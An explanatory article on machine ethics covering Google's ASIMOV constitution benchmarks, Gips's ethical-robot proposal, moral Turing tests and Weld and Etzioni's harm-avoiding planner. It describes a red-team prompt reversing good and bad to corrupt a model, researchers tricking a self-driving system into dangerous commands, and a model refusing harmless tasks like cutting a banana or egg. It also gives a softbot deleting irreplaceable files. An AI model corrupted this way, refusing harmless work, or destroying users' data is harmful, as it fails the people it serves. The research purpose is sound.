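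The rules also come from the pictures. The one with the chainsaw led to "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Software combines thousands of such rules into a constitution. The most successful method adds a rule only if it doesn't repeat an earlier one or raise an ethical problem.

A language model can then amend the rules automatically. It generates a situation in which a rule gives the wrong answer, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats the process. For Asimov's First Law, it produced the case of a robot that refuses to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, and it amended the law to say that the robot should minimise harm. The amendment allows the surgery, but it turns a deontological rule into a largely consequentialist one. A robot that minimises harm may have a reason to hurt one person to spare two, which the original wording forbade.

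### How much the rules helped

The researchers gave each constitution to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, and asked whether each instruction violated it. Without a constitution, they asked whether the instruction was undesirable. The score is the percentage of answers that agreed with the human labels, and guessing would score about 50%.

They also repeated the test with a prompt instructing the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. A constitution that scores well under this prompt must contain guidance that does not depend on the model's own values.

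| Constitution | Length in characters | Ordinary prompt | Good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Two lines named "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

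Sermanet and colleagues report a best result of 84.3%, the average of the two scores in the last row. Under the ordinary prompt, the same constitution scored only 4.1 points higher than no constitution. That gap probably overstates the constitution's benefit, because it scored highest of 339 constitutions on the same questions, and the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. The Three Laws scored 1.5 points higher than no constitution, or about 17 more answers if every label counts equally.

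So most of the good judgment came from the model rather than the rules. "Do no harm" scored 86.3% on its own, although it gives a model almost no new information. Rules could even lower the score, and one generated set of 32 scored 79.1% before any amendment.

Constitutions made a much bigger difference when the prompt reversed good and bad. This is partly due to the test's design, since whether an instruction breaks a written rule is a more factual question than whether it is desirable. The prompt also told the model to follow its constitution strictly, which a real attacker would have no reason to do.

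In a smaller experiment, Sermanet and colleagues had a second model check seven dangerous commands, such as ignoring a stop sign, against the camera images. Earlier researchers had tricked a self-driving system into producing these commands. The second model caught all seven with some constitutions. It did the same with no constitution once the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and a reminder that the situation was real, so the second check seems to have mattered more than the rules.

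### Specific rules and general ones

"Do not exit the fenced area" means the same to a well-meaning model and a corrupted one because applying it requires no judgment about what is good, but "Do what is best for humanity" means whatever the model thinks is best. This probably explains why, in the table, the "Good Person" text does best under the ordinary prompt but loses more than 27 points when good and bad are reversed, while the longest constitution loses fewer than seven.

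Each specific rule covers little, so a constitution needs many of them. The longest constitution is about 800 times the length of the Three Laws, roughly as long as a short novel, and a robot's model would have to process all of it before making a decision. That length also weakens one of the main arguments for constitutions, that people can read, argue about and edit them. The 32 rules from science fiction are a better compromise, since they score only about two points lower on average than the longest constitution and are 24 times shorter.

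Clarke's prediction holds up well. The detailed set lost its simplicity, and the short ones are fuzzy generalities. Amending the rules didn't solve this problem, because after several rounds they became wordy and drifted towards similar general ideas. He was wrong only in thinking that a fuzzy document could not control a machine at all, since it can if the machine can already interpret the words fairly well.

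### Testing models on science fiction

The dilemmas from science fiction come from a companion study, *SciFi-Benchmark*, by Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025). They had a language model recall the moments in 824 novels, films, television series and science books when a robot or an AI made an important decision. The model described each moment, the machine's choice and some alternatives. This gave 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

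People judged only a small sample, 264 answers to 51 questions, from six works that included "Runaround", *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The main results cover the 189 answers on which all the raters agreed. The fictional machines' decisions matched human judgment 21.2% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched it 79.4% of the time without a constitution and 91.0% with the Three Laws.

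Sermanet and colleagues attribute the highest score, 95.8%, to constitutions generated from science fiction in their summary, but their results show that Asimov's Three Laws achieved it after one automatic amendment. The same amendment made the laws much weaker against a corrupted model. With good and bad reversed, it lowered their score from 70.9% to 45.0%, while the longest generated constitution scored 92.3%.

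The questions are easy in some respects. There were only three raters, and excluding every answer they disagreed about removed the hardest choices. The model had written the questions from its memory of the stories, so it may have recognised them. Fiction also makes some questions easy to answer, such as whether a defence computer should launch a nuclear strike on cities.

Sermanet and colleagues nevertheless drew a broad conclusion from Gemini's response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip example, in which an AI ordered to make paperclips turns everything on Earth into them. Bostrom uses the example to illustrate the view that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Gemini rejected the destructive options, and the researchers argue that broad intelligence naturally brings common sense and so makes the paperclip case unlikely.

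Their result counts against one version of the story, in which the machine misunderstands its orders. It does not address Bostrom's version, in which the machine could understand what people wanted and still pursue something else. A machine with bad goals could pass a test of which answer people would approve of, because the test measures understanding.

### From judging a scene to acting in it

Google's technical report *Gemini Robotics* (March 2025) offered its models' results on ASIMOV questions as "some initial assurances" of safety. The models were answering questions about scenes. A robot whose model correctly answers that it shouldn't point a knife at anyone still has to notice the person behind it, keep track of the blade as its arm turns, and stop in time. According to *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with bodies, a single action by a robot can also immediately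 change the risks in a scene, which a fixed list of questions cannot capture.

A second version of the benchmark came closer to these problems. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested the leading models of September 2025 on written accident scenes, short generated videos, and pictures with a robot's physical limits. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in the written scenes about 92% of the time. The best score for predicting how an action would change the danger was 74%. GPT-5 was 40 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less accurate.

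Models also had to name the last moment in each video at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were within 0.75 seconds of the human ones on average, and within half a second in 56% of the videos. At a normal walking pace, a person covers about a metre in 0.75 seconds.

The models did worst on the pictures that tested physical limits. A typical rule was that the robot could not lift anything over 20 kilograms, and the model had to point to the objects the robot could safely handle. Models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The rule was about as clear as Clarke could have wanted, but the models failed because they had to work out from a picture what an object weighs, or whether it would twist out of the gripper.

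Such failures can be partly fixed. Models failed less often when they reasoned longer before answering, and Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on just 200 examples and got a lower violation rate than any of the leading models. Models have also improved a great deal since 2025, so these percentages reflect the models available then.

Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced a third test, Google's ASIMOV-Agentic, of whether a model can supervise a robot as it works. The test is meant for robots in which one model plans and a second turns the plan into movement. It measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

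*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the planning model stopped a physical humanoid robot when a person came near and let it resume work only once the area was clear. The paper does not give the number of trials or the failure rate. The result is better evidence than a correct answer about a picture, because the model had to detect a real person and a real machine had to stop. But the rule is about as simple as a safety rule can be, and it resembles the fence rule more than the First Law.

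Small error rates matter in robots because robots act so often. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day if it acts as intended 99% of the time. Google plans for such mistakes by combining several kinds of safeguard. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others are supposed to cover.

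### Clarke's difficulties today

Language models have eased the problem of ambiguous terms, because a robot can now use a word like "fragile" without anyone writing a formal definition. Borderline cases are still difficult. Sermanet and colleagues connected a model with a constitution to a video call and asked it about objects on a table. It correctly allowed a knife to cut a banana and refused to let it cut a hand. On another occasion it refused to let the knife cut the banana, because bananas are fragile. It also objected to cutting an egg because an egg is a living thing, a claim some people would accept and others would find absurd.

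The model now makes judgments that the programmer used to make. This makes robots far more capable, but it also means that the rules constrain them less than they seem to. A short constitution won't correct a model's poor judgment, and a long one is hard for people to check. Machines can now handle complexity more easily, even though it has become harder for people to follow.

Deadlock remains possible because the software that combines rules compares them only in pairs and can miss a conflict among three or more. Sermanet and colleagues leave such conflicts to future work. Unlike Speedy, a robot that asks for help when it is unsure can escape a deadlock if somebody answers in time. Asking for help also eases the problem of autonomy, but the model still determines when to ask, and a robot that is confidently wrong won't.

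Auditors can at least read a constitution, which they could never do with a positronic brain. Sermanet and colleagues suggest giving each robot's copy a digital fingerprint and comparing it regularly with the official version. This would detect tampering with the text but wouldn't show that the robot obeys it. ASIMOV-Agentic tests obedience more directly, but only for the model. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, passing this test doesn't certify the whole machine or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

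Written rules have helped most with adaptation. One generated rule told robots not to touch door handles without adult supervision. A hospital might want to keep that rule, but a household would probably delete it, which would only require editing a line of text. Clarke had feared that a robot's values would be impossible to find and replace. But a small edit can have unintended effects. A single round of amendments meant to improve the Three Laws lowered their ASIMOV score from 85.1% to 83.0% under the ordinary prompt, and from 65.1% to 56.5% with good and bad reversed. Anyone who changes a robot's constitution would therefore have to test the robot again.

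## Gips's proposal that robots reason from ethical theory

James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, rejected the Three Laws in *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1991), two years before Clarke asked whether they could control real machines. Gips set aside how to implement the laws and objected to their content, writing, "These are laws for slaves." He wanted robots to behave "more like equals, more like ethical people", so he looked at philosophers' theories of how people should behave and asked which ones a computer could use.

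Gips did not explain the remark about slaves. He may have meant that the laws are unfair to robots, as Anderson later argued. *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition* adds that the Three Laws sustain a society that depends on robots by confining them to their place, just as slave laws in Britain's American colonies sustained slavery by confining slaves to theirs. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson took the opposite view in *Robots Should Be Slaves*. By "slaves" she meant owned servants, not owned people. She held that a robot can be a servant without being a person, and that treating it as more than a servant has drawbacks.

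Bryson's objection matters only if Gips thought robots were persons, and he left that open. Even if robots are not persons, Asimov's Second Law would let a student order a robot to write his essay and then to swear that it hadn't, orders that an ethical person would refuse.

### A formula for the best result

Gips began with consequentialist theories, which judge actions by their results. A robot that reasons this way needs four things:

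- a way to describe the situation it is in
- a way to generate possible actions
- a way to predict the situation that each action would lead to
- a way to evaluate how good that situation would be

The robot then takes the action with the best predicted result. Gips admitted that prediction is extremely difficult to program, and the robots that Alan Winfield later built could do it only for a few simple movements. For Gips, the ethical part of the process was evaluating the predicted results. The other steps are not specific to ethics, since a robot burglar would also need to describe a house, think of ways in and predict which of them would wake the owner.

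Most proposals for evaluating a situation measure how well things go for each person and add up the results. Gips gave them a common form:

Σ *wᵢpᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the amount of pleasure, happiness or other good that person *i* gets, and *wᵢ* is that person's weight in the decision. The robot multiplies the two for each person and adds the products.

Suppose a household robot has a free afternoon. It can overhaul its own joints (A), drive Ann to a concert (B), or cook dinner for Ann and Ben (C). Ben is already worse off than Ann. The benefits to the robot, Ann and Ben, in invented units, are (5, 1, 1) for A, (0, 8, 0) for B and (1, 3, 3) for C.

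| Weights for robot, Ann, Ben | A: overhaul | B: concert | C: dinner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist: 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | A |
| Altruist: 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 8 | 6 | B |
| Equal: 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 8 | 7 | B |
| Ben counts double: 1, 1, 2 | 8 | 8 | 10 | C |

The robot predicts the same results in every row, and the weights alone determine which action it takes. Whoever sets the weights therefore makes the moral choice. Any weight above 4/3 for Ben, not just double, is enough to switch the robot from the concert to the dinner. Studying Ann and Ben, even for years, would not tell the robot whether 4/3 is too much.

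Gips listed such weightings without choosing one. He noted that utilitarians count everyone equally but that few people do, since most would not sacrifice a close relative to save two strangers in a distant country. A manufacturer might be tempted to favor the robot's owner in the same way. The altruist's weights conflict with Gips's wish for robots that are our equals, because a robot that gives itself a weight of zero has even less reason to look after itself than one that follows Asimov's Third Law.

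Besides setting the weights, someone has to make moral choices about what *p* measures and who counts as a person. Gips asked about strangers, fetuses, people in terminal comas, whales and robots. He also saw a "tremendous problem" in measuring different people's happiness on a single scale. Suppose the robot has overestimated Ann's enjoyment and all her numbers should be half as large. With equal weights, the overhaul now scores 6.5, the concert 4 and the dinner 5.5, so the robot should have worked on its joints. Halving Ann's weight would have changed the totals in the same way. Someone who saw only the robot's choices could not tell whether it had misjudged Ann's enjoyment or given her less weight.

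A sum also lets one person's gain offset another's injury. If a fourth action gave Ann 20 and took 10 from Ben, it would score 10 with equal weights and beat all the others. Gips mentioned giving the worse-off more weight as one answer to this kind of injustice. Doubling Ben's weight works here because it reduces the score to zero. But if Ann gained 40, the robot would still hurt Ben even with his weight doubled.

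### Ten rules and their exceptions

Gips thought that deontological theories, which forbid some actions regardless of their results, were more promising for programmers. A rule against hurting people could protect Ben whatever Ann stood to gain. Gips doubted that a reasoning program could easily apply Kant's principle, and he preferred a list of ten rules that the American philosopher Bernard Gert had published in 1988. Seven are prohibitions: do not kill, cause pain, disable, take away freedom, take away pleasure, deceive or cheat. The other three require people to keep their promises, obey the law and do their duty.

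As a code for robots, Gert's rules differ from Asimov's laws in useful ways. They require obedience to the law rather than to any human, and they forbid the lie about the student's essay. They also have no inaction clause, so a robot that followed them would not drag technicians out of weak radiation against their will. But it could also walk past a drowning stranger without breaking a rule, unless rescue was part of its job.

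The rules can conflict. Gips imagined a robot that makes a promise and then realises that keeping it might cause someone pain. One common solution is to treat the rules as Ross's prima facie duties, each of which gives way to a stronger one. Under Gert's own test, someone may break a rule only if an impartial rational person could support publicly allowing everyone to break it in such a case. Gips found this "reasonable but tough to implement".

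Gert's test does not tell a robot how to describe the exception it is considering, and the verdict can depend on the description. Suppose a robot promises an old man not to tell his daughter that he fell, and then notices that his wrist is broken. An impartial person would probably reject an exception that lets robots reveal a secret whenever they think it best for the person, because nobody would confide in a robot again. Hardly anyone would object to an exception that lets robots get help for a broken bone, yet both describe the same act.

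Gips also raised the possibility that some conflicts have no solution, so that a person is obliged to do two incompatible things. If so, better reasoning would not resolve the conflict, and the robot would still have to act.

### Learning good habits

Virtue ethics suggested a design without a formula or a list of rules. Aristotle thought that people learn moral virtues by practice and become just "by doing just acts". Gips saw a resemblance to connectionism, the approach to artificial intelligence that trains networks of simple units on examples. Both rely more on training than on abstract theory and stress perception over reasoning with symbols. He pointed to the philosopher Paul Churchland, who had described moral knowledge in these terms in 1989.

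The comparison still describes how engineers build AI, since almost all current systems are trained networks. It leaves open who decides which acts are just. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes one answer, a model called Delphi that researchers trained on moral judgments from large numbers of ordinary people. Delphi did much better than general models such as GPT-4 and adjusted to small changes in context, but it picked up the biases and cultural limits of its training data. It also learned only to judge descriptions of acts, whereas Aristotle was describing people who practise the acts themselves.

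### Robots as saints or advisers

Gips thought that a robot could live by utilitarianism, though critics often object that no person could. Someone who always asks what would do the most good can't eat in a restaurant while the money could feed starving children, or go to the cinema while the price of a ticket could help vaccinate babies. A government or a rich philanthropist could build thousands of robot moral saints and send them out to help people. Gips also wondered whether people would like the consequences.

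The owner of a saintly robot might object to its sacrifices even if the robot does not, since it has no reason to clean the owner's kitchen while anyone nearby needs help more. Allen and colleagues raised a milder case in 2006, asking whether a robot should rush to help a stranger if this delays its owner's tasks, and whether the owner should be able to choose in the settings. If the owner switched this help off, the robot would no longer be saintly. A saintly robot is also not obviously an equal, because a robot that works for others all day and keeps nothing for itself is close to the slave that Gips objected to, even if its orders come from a theory rather than a person.

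Gips briefly suggested that a robot could instead advise people on what would be best to do and why. This would avoid much of the trouble with saints, because people could reject the advice and do something else, such as going to the cinema.

### What programmers might learn about ethics

Gips built none of these robots and called his paper speculative. He knew of one working program, which Jack Adams-Webber and Kenneth Ford presented at the same workshop under the title "A Conscience for Pinocchio". The program drew on psychological research into how people think about ethics rather than a philosopher's theory. In the other companion paper, Umar Khan offered ideas for designing ethical systems that learn. Gips regarded the two papers as important first steps in a new field. Twenty years later, Allen still thought that machines that could follow moral principles, let alone understand them,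 were far off.

Gips thought the task was difficult partly because ethical theories that seem well worked out in books are too vague to program. He borrowed the computer scientist Donald Knuth's idea that a person really understands something only after expressing it as an algorithm, and hoped that people who tried to program ethics would learn to behave better themselves. The weighted sum supports at least the idea that programming ethics improves understanding, because the programmer has to decide whether Ben should count for more than Ann, a question people can avoid when they praise "the greatest good." Gips also wondered whether philosophers were the right experts, and whether an engineer should instead follow Mother Teresa around, ask why she made each decision and build her reasoning into a program.

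### Whether good behaviour is enough

Gips asked whether a robot with such a program, even if it always chose well, would be ethical or only behave as if it were. He compared this question with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about whether a computer that converses in Chinese understands it. Nobody can observe another person's mind directly, so people already infer understanding from behaviour. Ethics adds the problem of free will, because a robot that follows its program may not have chosen to be good. Gips gave no answer but noted that one could ask whether a human's free will is essentially different from a robot's.

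The philosopher Kenneth Himma gave a firmer answer in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*. He argued that being a moral agent means being accountable, and that praise and blame make sense only for something that can feel states such as pride and shame. This is a good reason not to punish a robot that feels nothing, but machine ethicists can accept his argument and still want the robot to behave well.

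### The moral Turing test

Colin Allen came to these questions from the study of animal minds. In an interview with the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), he recalled bringing in an ethicist colleague, Gary Varner, because he was not an ethicist himself. Like Gips, he started by asking whether a computer could run Kant's or Bentham's theory. In the resulting paper, published in 2000, Allen, Varner and Jason Zinser also asked how anyone would know that a machine had succeeded.

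The proposed moral Turing test adapts Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The moral version limits the conversation to morality. The machine counts as a moral agent if questioners can't identify it more often than chance. The test is attractive because followers of Kant and Bentham could both use it without first agreeing on what makes an act right.

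Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, point out, however, that someone can correctly say that helping people is good and never help anyone. Allen, Varner and Zinser had anticipated this problem with a second version of the test, in which the judge reads pairs of descriptions of things that a person and a machine did. Thomas and Hussain object that a description is still not an action. This objection seems too strict, because an accurate record of what a robot did is evidence of how it acts, and courts rely largely on such evidence to judge people. The weakness is that whoever chooses the records could pick a few good deeds, which would not be enough to show how the robot behaves the rest of the time.

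One of Gips's saints would fail the second version of the test, because the judge would soon recognise the one who never spends money on the cinema. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore proposed a comparative test, which the machine passes unless the judge finds it less moral than the human. Saints can pass this test, but a judge who follows Kant and one who follows Bentham may disagree about which act is worse, and the test was meant to avoid that kind of disagreement. It also makes ordinary human conduct the standard, which may be too low for a machine that looks after thousands of patients.

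*Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* (2021) tried to turn the idea into a practical test for care robots. In its story, a robot called Aimer brings sweets to a boy with bad teeth. The boy presses a "like" button, while his parents and grandmother press "dislike". Each parent's vote counts twice as much as his, so the next day the robot refuses to bring him sweets. Aimer uses Gips's weighted sum, but it adds up votes instead of happiness and weights them by authority instead of need. When the boy then asks Aimer to take sweets secretly from a neighbour, it refuses because stealing is wrong, regardless of the votes.

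The researchers asked 422 pupils at three primary schools in Seoul what they would do in Aimer's place and why. A future care robot would pass the test if it answered much as the children did. No robot took the test, and a machine could pass by choosing the right answers on a questionnaire. A ten-year-old's moral judgment is also a low standard for a robot that looks after someone who is ill.

Philosophers still disagree about whether any such test could be enough. *When is any agent a moral agent?* (2013) rejects a single pass-or-fail test and suggests mapping the kind and degree of moral agency a machine has. Bohn argued in *The Moral Turing Test: a defense* (2024) that the test is good enough to establish that a machine acts morally. Diane Proudfoot disagreed, and Bohn answered her in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

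Language models have made the test easy to run. For *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without revealing who had written which. The participants rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness, which was enough to pass the comparative test. It failed the original test because participants guessed the source better than chance. They may have recognised the model because its answers seemed better, which is the problem that led Allen, Varner and Zinser to propose the comparison. Since the study tested only written evaluations, it provides little evidence of how a robot would act.

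It is more relevant to Gips's adviser, which gives moral judgments in words. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, found that 230 people also tended to prefer language models' moral assessments to human ones, but agreed with an assessment less when they believed a machine had written it. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, raised the opposite worry about the GPT-4 study, that people who find a machine's moral views persuasive may act on bad advice without questioning it. An adviser built on Gips's formula could at least show its weights, so someone who thought Ben deserved more could change the number and see whether the advice changed. A language model can give a persuasive reason for its advice, but that reason may not be what produced the advice.

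## Weld and Etzioni's planner that avoids doing harm

Gips's consequentialist robot needed a score for every outcome before it could choose an action. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, proposed a method that requires much less. A person lists conditions the machine must not upset, and the machine checks every action against the list while planning. The two computer scientists, both at the University of Washington, based their proposal on Asimov's First Law. They expected society to reject autonomous machines unless someone found a believable way to make them safe.

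Weld and Etzioni began with two examples of failure. In the first, someone orders a construction robot to fill a pothole. The robot fills it, but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In the second, someone orders a softbot to bring disk usage below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape. Both machines do exactly what they were ordered to do, unlike Speedy, which got stuck circling the selenium pool. But the people giving the orders specified only one condition and took for granted that the rest of the world would stay roughly as it was.

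Unlike the imaginary highway robot, the softbot was a working program. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes how it ran UNIX commands and used the early internet for its user. If the user wanted to send the budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University, the softbot would look up every Mitchell there, ask the user to choose if it found several, and work out how to deliver the memos. Etzioni and Weld saw the greatest danger in this ability to plan, since a program that finds its own way to reach a goal may find one that its user would never have accepted.

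### How a planner finds a plan

The proposal builds on classical planning, an established method in AI. A classical planner starts with a list of facts about the world, a goal and a library of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The planner looks for an action whose effects achieve the goal, treats that action's preconditions as new goals, and repeats this until all remaining goals are already true. When it gets stuck, it goes back and tries another action.

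A sound planner produces only plans that achieve the goal. That guarantee does not protect the owner of the documents, because deleting them achieves the goal.

### Conditions the agent may not disturb

Weld and Etzioni's main device is a constraint, dont-disturb(*C*), which forbids the agent to spoil a condition *C* that holds when it receives an order. Suppose a plan has *n* actions. Let *W*₀ describe the world at the start, and let *W*ⱼ describe it after action *j*. The plan satisfies the constraint if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every substitution *θ*:

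if *W*₀ ⊨ *Cθ*, then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *Cθ*

The symbol ⊨ means that the description on the left entails the statement on the right, and *θ* replaces the variables in *C* with particular things. In words, every instance of *C* that held at the start must still hold after each step.

For the disk, the constraint is:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", so each *f* must either be on tape or still exist as a file. The agent may delete a file only if there is a copy on tape.

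The agent has to avoid new violations but need not repair old ones. In Weld and Etzioni's example, a rule keeps all of Gore's files private, but the agent may leave a file readable if it already was when the order arrived. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so no set of them can ever conflict. A softbot under these constraints can't end up like Asimov's mind-reading robot Herbie, who collapsed because both speaking and staying silent would hurt someone. The drawback is that the constraints don't cover harm that results from doing nothing.

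### Archiving the file before deleting it

Whenever the planner considers a new action, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint and works out when the effect would break it. Suppose the planner considers deleting a document called paper.tex. The deletion would break the constraint if paper.tex is not on tape, and it isn't. The planner then has four possible repairs:

- **Disavow:** If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and the planner can add it. This doesn't apply here, because paper.tex exists.
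- **Confront:** Some effects happen only under a certain condition, and the planner can make that condition false. For example, moving a file into a folder may destroy an older file, but only if the two have the same name, so the planner could rename the older one first. This doesn't work for paper.tex, because the delete command removes it under any condition.
- **Evade:** The planner can make another part of the constraint true, so that the effect no longer breaks it. Here that means getting paper.tex onto tape.
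- **Refuse:** The planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach the goal.

The planner must therefore either evade or refuse. To evade, it determines what has to be true before the deletion for paper.tex to be on tape afterwards. Deleting a file doesn't change what is on a tape, so the copy has to be there already. The planner makes this a new goal and achieves it by putting the archive command before the deletion.

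| Moment | On tape? | Still a file? | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No | Yes | Holds |
| After archiving | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| After deleting | Yes | No | Holds |
| After deleting without archiving | No | No | Broken |

The user gets the disk space and keeps the document. A filter that only blocked harmful actions would also have saved the document, but it would have left the disk full. If there were no tape drive, the planner would drop this deletion and try another way to free space, such as deleting files that already had copies. It would refuse the user's order only if it found no harmless way to carry it out.

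### What the check costs

Weld and Etzioni wanted a check a computer could perform quickly. Comparing one action with one constraint takes time proportional to *ec*, where *e* is the number of separate facts in the action's effects and *c* is the number in the constraint. An action with five effects and a constraint with two parts would need about ten comparisons. Most of the repairs are also quick. For example, refusing takes a fixed time, and disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the starting description.

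The number of plans the planner will have to consider is harder to predict. Refusing an action removes a branch of the search, which sometimes makes planning faster. But any remaining safe plan may be much longer, so the planner may have to search far deeper. If no safe plan exists, it may never stop searching. Confronting and evading keep the branch but can add goals.

Weld and Etzioni had considered other designs. An agent that ranked every state of the world by value, as Gips's formula would, might have to examine every possible plan to find the best, while theirs could stop at the first plan that reached the goal and broke no constraint. Proving in a general logic that each action was harmless would take too long. Engineers could also build safe reactions into an agent that didn't plan, but they would have to redo those reactions for every goal and for every user with a different idea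 of harm.

The method that needs less computation can't make trade-offs. An agent under the tape constraint would not delete a blurred holiday photograph that hadn't been copied, even if a hospital's computer was about to run out of space. Gips's weighted sum handles that case easily if someone supplies the weights. Weld and Etzioni left open whether an agent could make such trade-offs without the heavy computation they were trying to avoid.

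### Cleaning up afterwards

Some conditions need to hold only when the agent has finished. To print a compressed file, a softbot has to uncompress it, and a rule against ever doing so would stop the job. For these cases there is a weaker constraint, restore(*C*). Let *G* be the user's goal and *W*ₙ the description of the world after the last action. The plan satisfies the constraint if, for every substitution *θ*:

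if *W*₀ ⊨ *Cθ*, then *W*ₙ ⊨ *Cθ* or *G* ⊨ ¬*Cθ*

The symbol ¬ means "not". In words, every instance of *C* that held at the start must hold again at the end, unless the goal requires it to be false. With restore(compressed(*f*)), the softbot uncompresses the file, prints it and compresses it again. If the user ordered the softbot to uncompress the file, it stays uncompressed.

Dont-disturb constraints override the user's goal, and the goal overrides restore constraints. An agent therefore refuses an order that it can carry out only by destroying protected files, but accepts one that will leave a mess. The planner first finds a safe plan without considering tidiness, then adds a cleanup goal for each mess the plan would make. If it can't achieve a cleanup goal, it gives up on it and tries the next. The planner therefore also allows messes that it has no means of cleaning up, while the formula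 allows only those that the goal itself requires.

Cleaning can make a new mess, as when someone wipes a worktop and crumbs fall on a clean floor. The planner therefore checks the cleanup actions too, and adds a step to sweep the floor or catch the crumbs. But it can still leave a mess unnecessarily. If it happens to choose a way of doing the job that makes a mess nobody can clean up, it won't go back and choose another. Going back would solve this but might mean searching through every way of doing the job.

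Weld and Etzioni found that the problem did not arise in the cases they examined, because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are easy to reverse. They presumably worked through these cases on paper, since that July they described their safety ideas as "preliminary and as yet unimplemented".

In the pothole example, the constraints work well only with the right condition. If the rule is dont-disturb(clear(lane)), the robot can never bring its steamroller onto the road, so it can't fill the hole. If the rule is restore(clear(lane)), it can fill the hole, but it will leave the oil slick behind if it can't remove it. A better rule is dont-disturb(clear(lane) ∨ closed(lane)), which requires the lane to be clear or closed to traffic at all times. The robot would then have to close the lane before starting, and it could not reopen it until the slick was gone. The two constraints can therefore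 handle the case, but only if the person writing the list thinks of closing the lane.

### Why they left inaction largely unsolved

Both constraints govern the agent's own actions. Asimov's inaction clause also requires robots to prevent harm from other causes, and Weld and Etzioni called an agent "vigilant" if it stops people from harming themselves. They pointed out that computers already have a simple form of vigilance in the prompt that makes a user confirm she wants to delete all her files.

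Weld and Etzioni suggested adding a name to each constraint. If the name was "self", the constraint would work as before. If it was "Sam", the agent would also try to stop Sam from breaking the constraint, or clean up after him. If it was "everyone", the agent would do this for all users. Weld and Etzioni then gave several reasons why this would be difficult.

The agent has no information about what other people are trying to do. If Sam has just uncompressed a file to read it, a vigilant softbot might compress it again. It would also need to detect when Sam had finished, or it might clear away his ingredients while he was still cooking. This is a bigger problem for tidying than for preventing irreversible damage, because a warning before a mass deletion is useful even if the computer has no information about why the user wants to delete the files.

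Weld and Etzioni also guessed that people would find vigilance "extremely annoying", though they had no users to test this on. The technicians in Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" face a similar annoyance, as robots keep dragging them out of radiation too weak to hurt them.

Finally, a vigilant agent might never get any work done. An agent that must avoid only the harm it causes can check just its own actions. But someone else could do something dangerous at any moment, and a vigilant agent that can't see everything might turn down useful work to keep watching. Limiting the time it spends watching would prevent this, but somebody would have to decide how much danger it could acceptably miss.

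### What the planner has to know

The guarantee that a plan is safe depends on the standard assumptions of classical planning, none of which a real softbot can count on. These are that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has exactly the effects the agent predicts.

The constraint protects less when the agent knows less, because it covers only what the agent's description of the starting state entails. If that description leaves out a folder, it entails nothing about the files inside, so the agent can delete the folder without breaking the constraint as defined. Engineers could instead let the agent delete only what it knows is safe to delete, but it would then have to investigate a great deal before doing anything. The working softbot was good at recognising gaps in its knowledge. For example,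 if it knew of one Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon, it did not assume there were no others. The safety proposal did not yet use that ability.

The assumption that nothing else changes fails on any shared computer. Suppose a colleague saves a new document a minute after the softbot receives its order. At the start the document was neither a file nor on tape, so the condition was false for it and the constraint doesn't protect it. The same definition conveniently lets the softbot delete temporary files it creates itself, but it also lets the softbot delete the colleague's document. Someone might also reuse the tape before the softbot deletes the original, or the tape drive might fail without reporting an error, so a careful agent would read the copy back first.

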